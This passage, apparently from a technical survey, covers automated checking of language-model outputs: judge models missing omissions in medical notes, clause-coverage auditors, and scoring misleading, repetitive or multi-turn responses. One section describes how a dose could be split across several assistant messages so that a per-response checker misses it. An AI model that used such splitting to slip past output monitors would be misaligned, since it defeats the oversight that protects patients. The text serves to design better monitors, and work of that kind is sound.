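In medical advice, omissions may do more damage than wrong statements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools on requests for specialist advice. Following their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Even a perfect detector of wrong statements would have missed them. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from omissions across the whole response, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the five other models scored 1.

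Reading the finished text isn't enough to find an omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judge models on notes of medical consultations, giving them access to the transcripts. They built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

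Across eight simple judge designs, the flawed copy of a note scored lower than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, with ties counted as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63% (50% is chance). Real use is harder because there is no correct copy for comparison. The best of the designs that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes. The choice of judge model makes some difference. When run on a Gemini model, one design flagged about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms below 4%.

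Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no text to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this with a simpler task, finding what someone has removed from a document. Models do poorly at it, but much better when a placeholder marks each gap.

Replacing the open question with a list of specific ones helped. One of Fox and colleagues' methods lists the facts in the transcript and checks each one against the note. It detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that follows the same procedure detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both still miss most omissions, and they fail when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. Fox's company, Composo, runs a judge of this kind in production, but that judge also did poorly, so the results do little to favour its existing product.

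R3 is much easier to check than these notes because the operator already knows what might be missing. The checker needs two yes-or-no questions: does the answer state a dose, and if so, does it tell the reader to confirm the dose with a pharmacist?

Longer documents need longer lists. Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026), in *CA-RAG*, generated agreements on sharing data between organisations and measured how many required clauses each one contained. Their auditor has a fixed list of questions, one per clause. For each question, it picks out the passages of the agreement that best match the question's wording, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether they answer it. The model also returns the supporting text. With $m$ questions, the score is

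$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\,\text{the document answers question } j\,]$$

An ordinary system, which looks up source documents before writing, produced agreements that covered 75.9% of the clauses. Listing the structural requirements in the writing model's prompt raised coverage to 78.7%. Also using the requirements to look up source documents gave 77.8% coverage and a slightly better combined compliance score. Listing the requirements in the prompt therefore worked about as well as also using them to look up documents, and both versions still omitted about a fifth of the clauses.

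The auditor's coverage figures differed from a manual assessment by 2.63 percentage points on average. The published percentages fit a list of 38 clauses, which would make the average error exactly one clause. This comparison uses totals, so a clause wrongly marked as covered would cancel out one wrongly marked as missing. Checking a rule like R3 requires the right answer on the individual item.

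Averaging can also hide a serious omission. Kumar and colleagues' compliance score is the geometric mean of clause coverage and four other measures, chosen so that weakness in one measure lowers the whole. But if a complete document loses one of its 38 clauses, the combined score is multiplied by only

$$\left(\frac{37}{38}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.995$$

if the other measures stay the same. If the reminder about the pharmacist were the missing clause, the score would fall by half a percent. An operator who regards the reminder as mandatory should treat it as a separate pass-or-fail test, much as Bell and colleagues rewrite an answer whenever any one principle gets a low grade.

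The auditor can cite a passage as evidence that a clause is present. If a clause is missing, the auditor has no passage to mark but can name the clause, which is enough to repair the document and more helpful than highlighting the nearest sentence.

### True sentences that add up to a violation

One-sidedness is a kind of omission, but a checklist handles it less well. Suppose a patient asks whether to have knee surgery, and the assistant describes six benefits and no risks. Every sentence can be true. After the third benefit the answer is one-sided, but the risks may come next. A checklist item such as "Does the answer mention a risk?" would catch this answer at the end, but it would pass one that gave six paragraphs to the benefits and half a sentence to infection. Judging balance requires reading the whole response and comparing the space and emphasis each side gets.

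True sentences can also imply something false. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, and the assistant writes, "Doctors have prescribed this medicine for thirty years. Many pregnant women have taken it." If both sentences are true but the medicine is known to harm the foetus, the answer is misleading, yet a detector of invented facts would not flag either sentence.

Suppose each sentence would be harmless alone and only the combination breaks a rule against misleading the user. Three reasonable ways to assign the blame give different results:

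| Method | First sentence | Second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence and see how far the violation score falls | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take the change in the score as each sentence arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average those changes over both possible orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reversing the two sentences would move all of the blame in the second row to the other sentence. (The third method gives the Shapley value from game theory.) A prefix score can still rise at the right moment, when the second sentence completes the implication. But a passage score has no clear target, and two careful annotators could mark different sentences without either being wrong.

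Repetition causes a similar problem. An assistant that writes "You should book the operation this week" once is giving advice, but ending every paragraph with it puts pressure on the user. Suppose that after one to five repetitions, the share of annotators who call the answer coercive is 0%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%. A prefix score trained on their labels should cross 0.5 at the fourth repetition, although the fourth sentence is the same as the first. A scoring head with access to the earlier text could in principle count repetitions, but the exact point at which repetition becomes a violation depends on where the developers set the threshold.

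Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model flagged only 25.7% of the unsafe responses in their StreamSafe test set by the end of the first sentence, but 90.9% by the end of the sixth. On SafeRLHF, it flagged 76.5% by the end of the first sentence. These responses contain general harm, not pressure or one-sidedness, so the results show only that evidence can build up over several sentences.

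### Harm spread over several turns

A user who can't get a dose in one answer may get it over several messages. The assistant might say in one message that the tablets contain 25 mg, in the next that adults usually take two at a time, and in a third that people take them morning and evening. Together the messages give a dose of 50 mg twice a day, which breaks R2.

A scorer that reads each response on its own has little chance of catching this, since "morning and evening" is harmless by itself. A scorer that reads the whole conversation could flag the violation in the second message, when the amount becomes clear. From then on the violation is permanent, like any other statement of a dose. A longer input therefore solves the problem for R2 in principle, provided that the training data include doses split across messages.

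Rules that require something are harder to apply to a conversation. If the assistant gives a dose in one message and the pharmacist reminder in the next, R3 as written leaves unclear whether it has complied. The first message is a violation if each response is checked separately, but not if the conversation is checked as a whole. The operator has to choose between these methods, considering that the patient may close the window before the second message arrives.

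A conversation also has no end marker. Suppose a rule says the assistant must at some point advise a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. No message makes a violation certain, because the patient might always write again. Alpern and Schneider's infinite runs fit a conversation better than a single response. To enforce such a rule, the operator has to add a deadline, such as the first reply after the patient mentions the pain.
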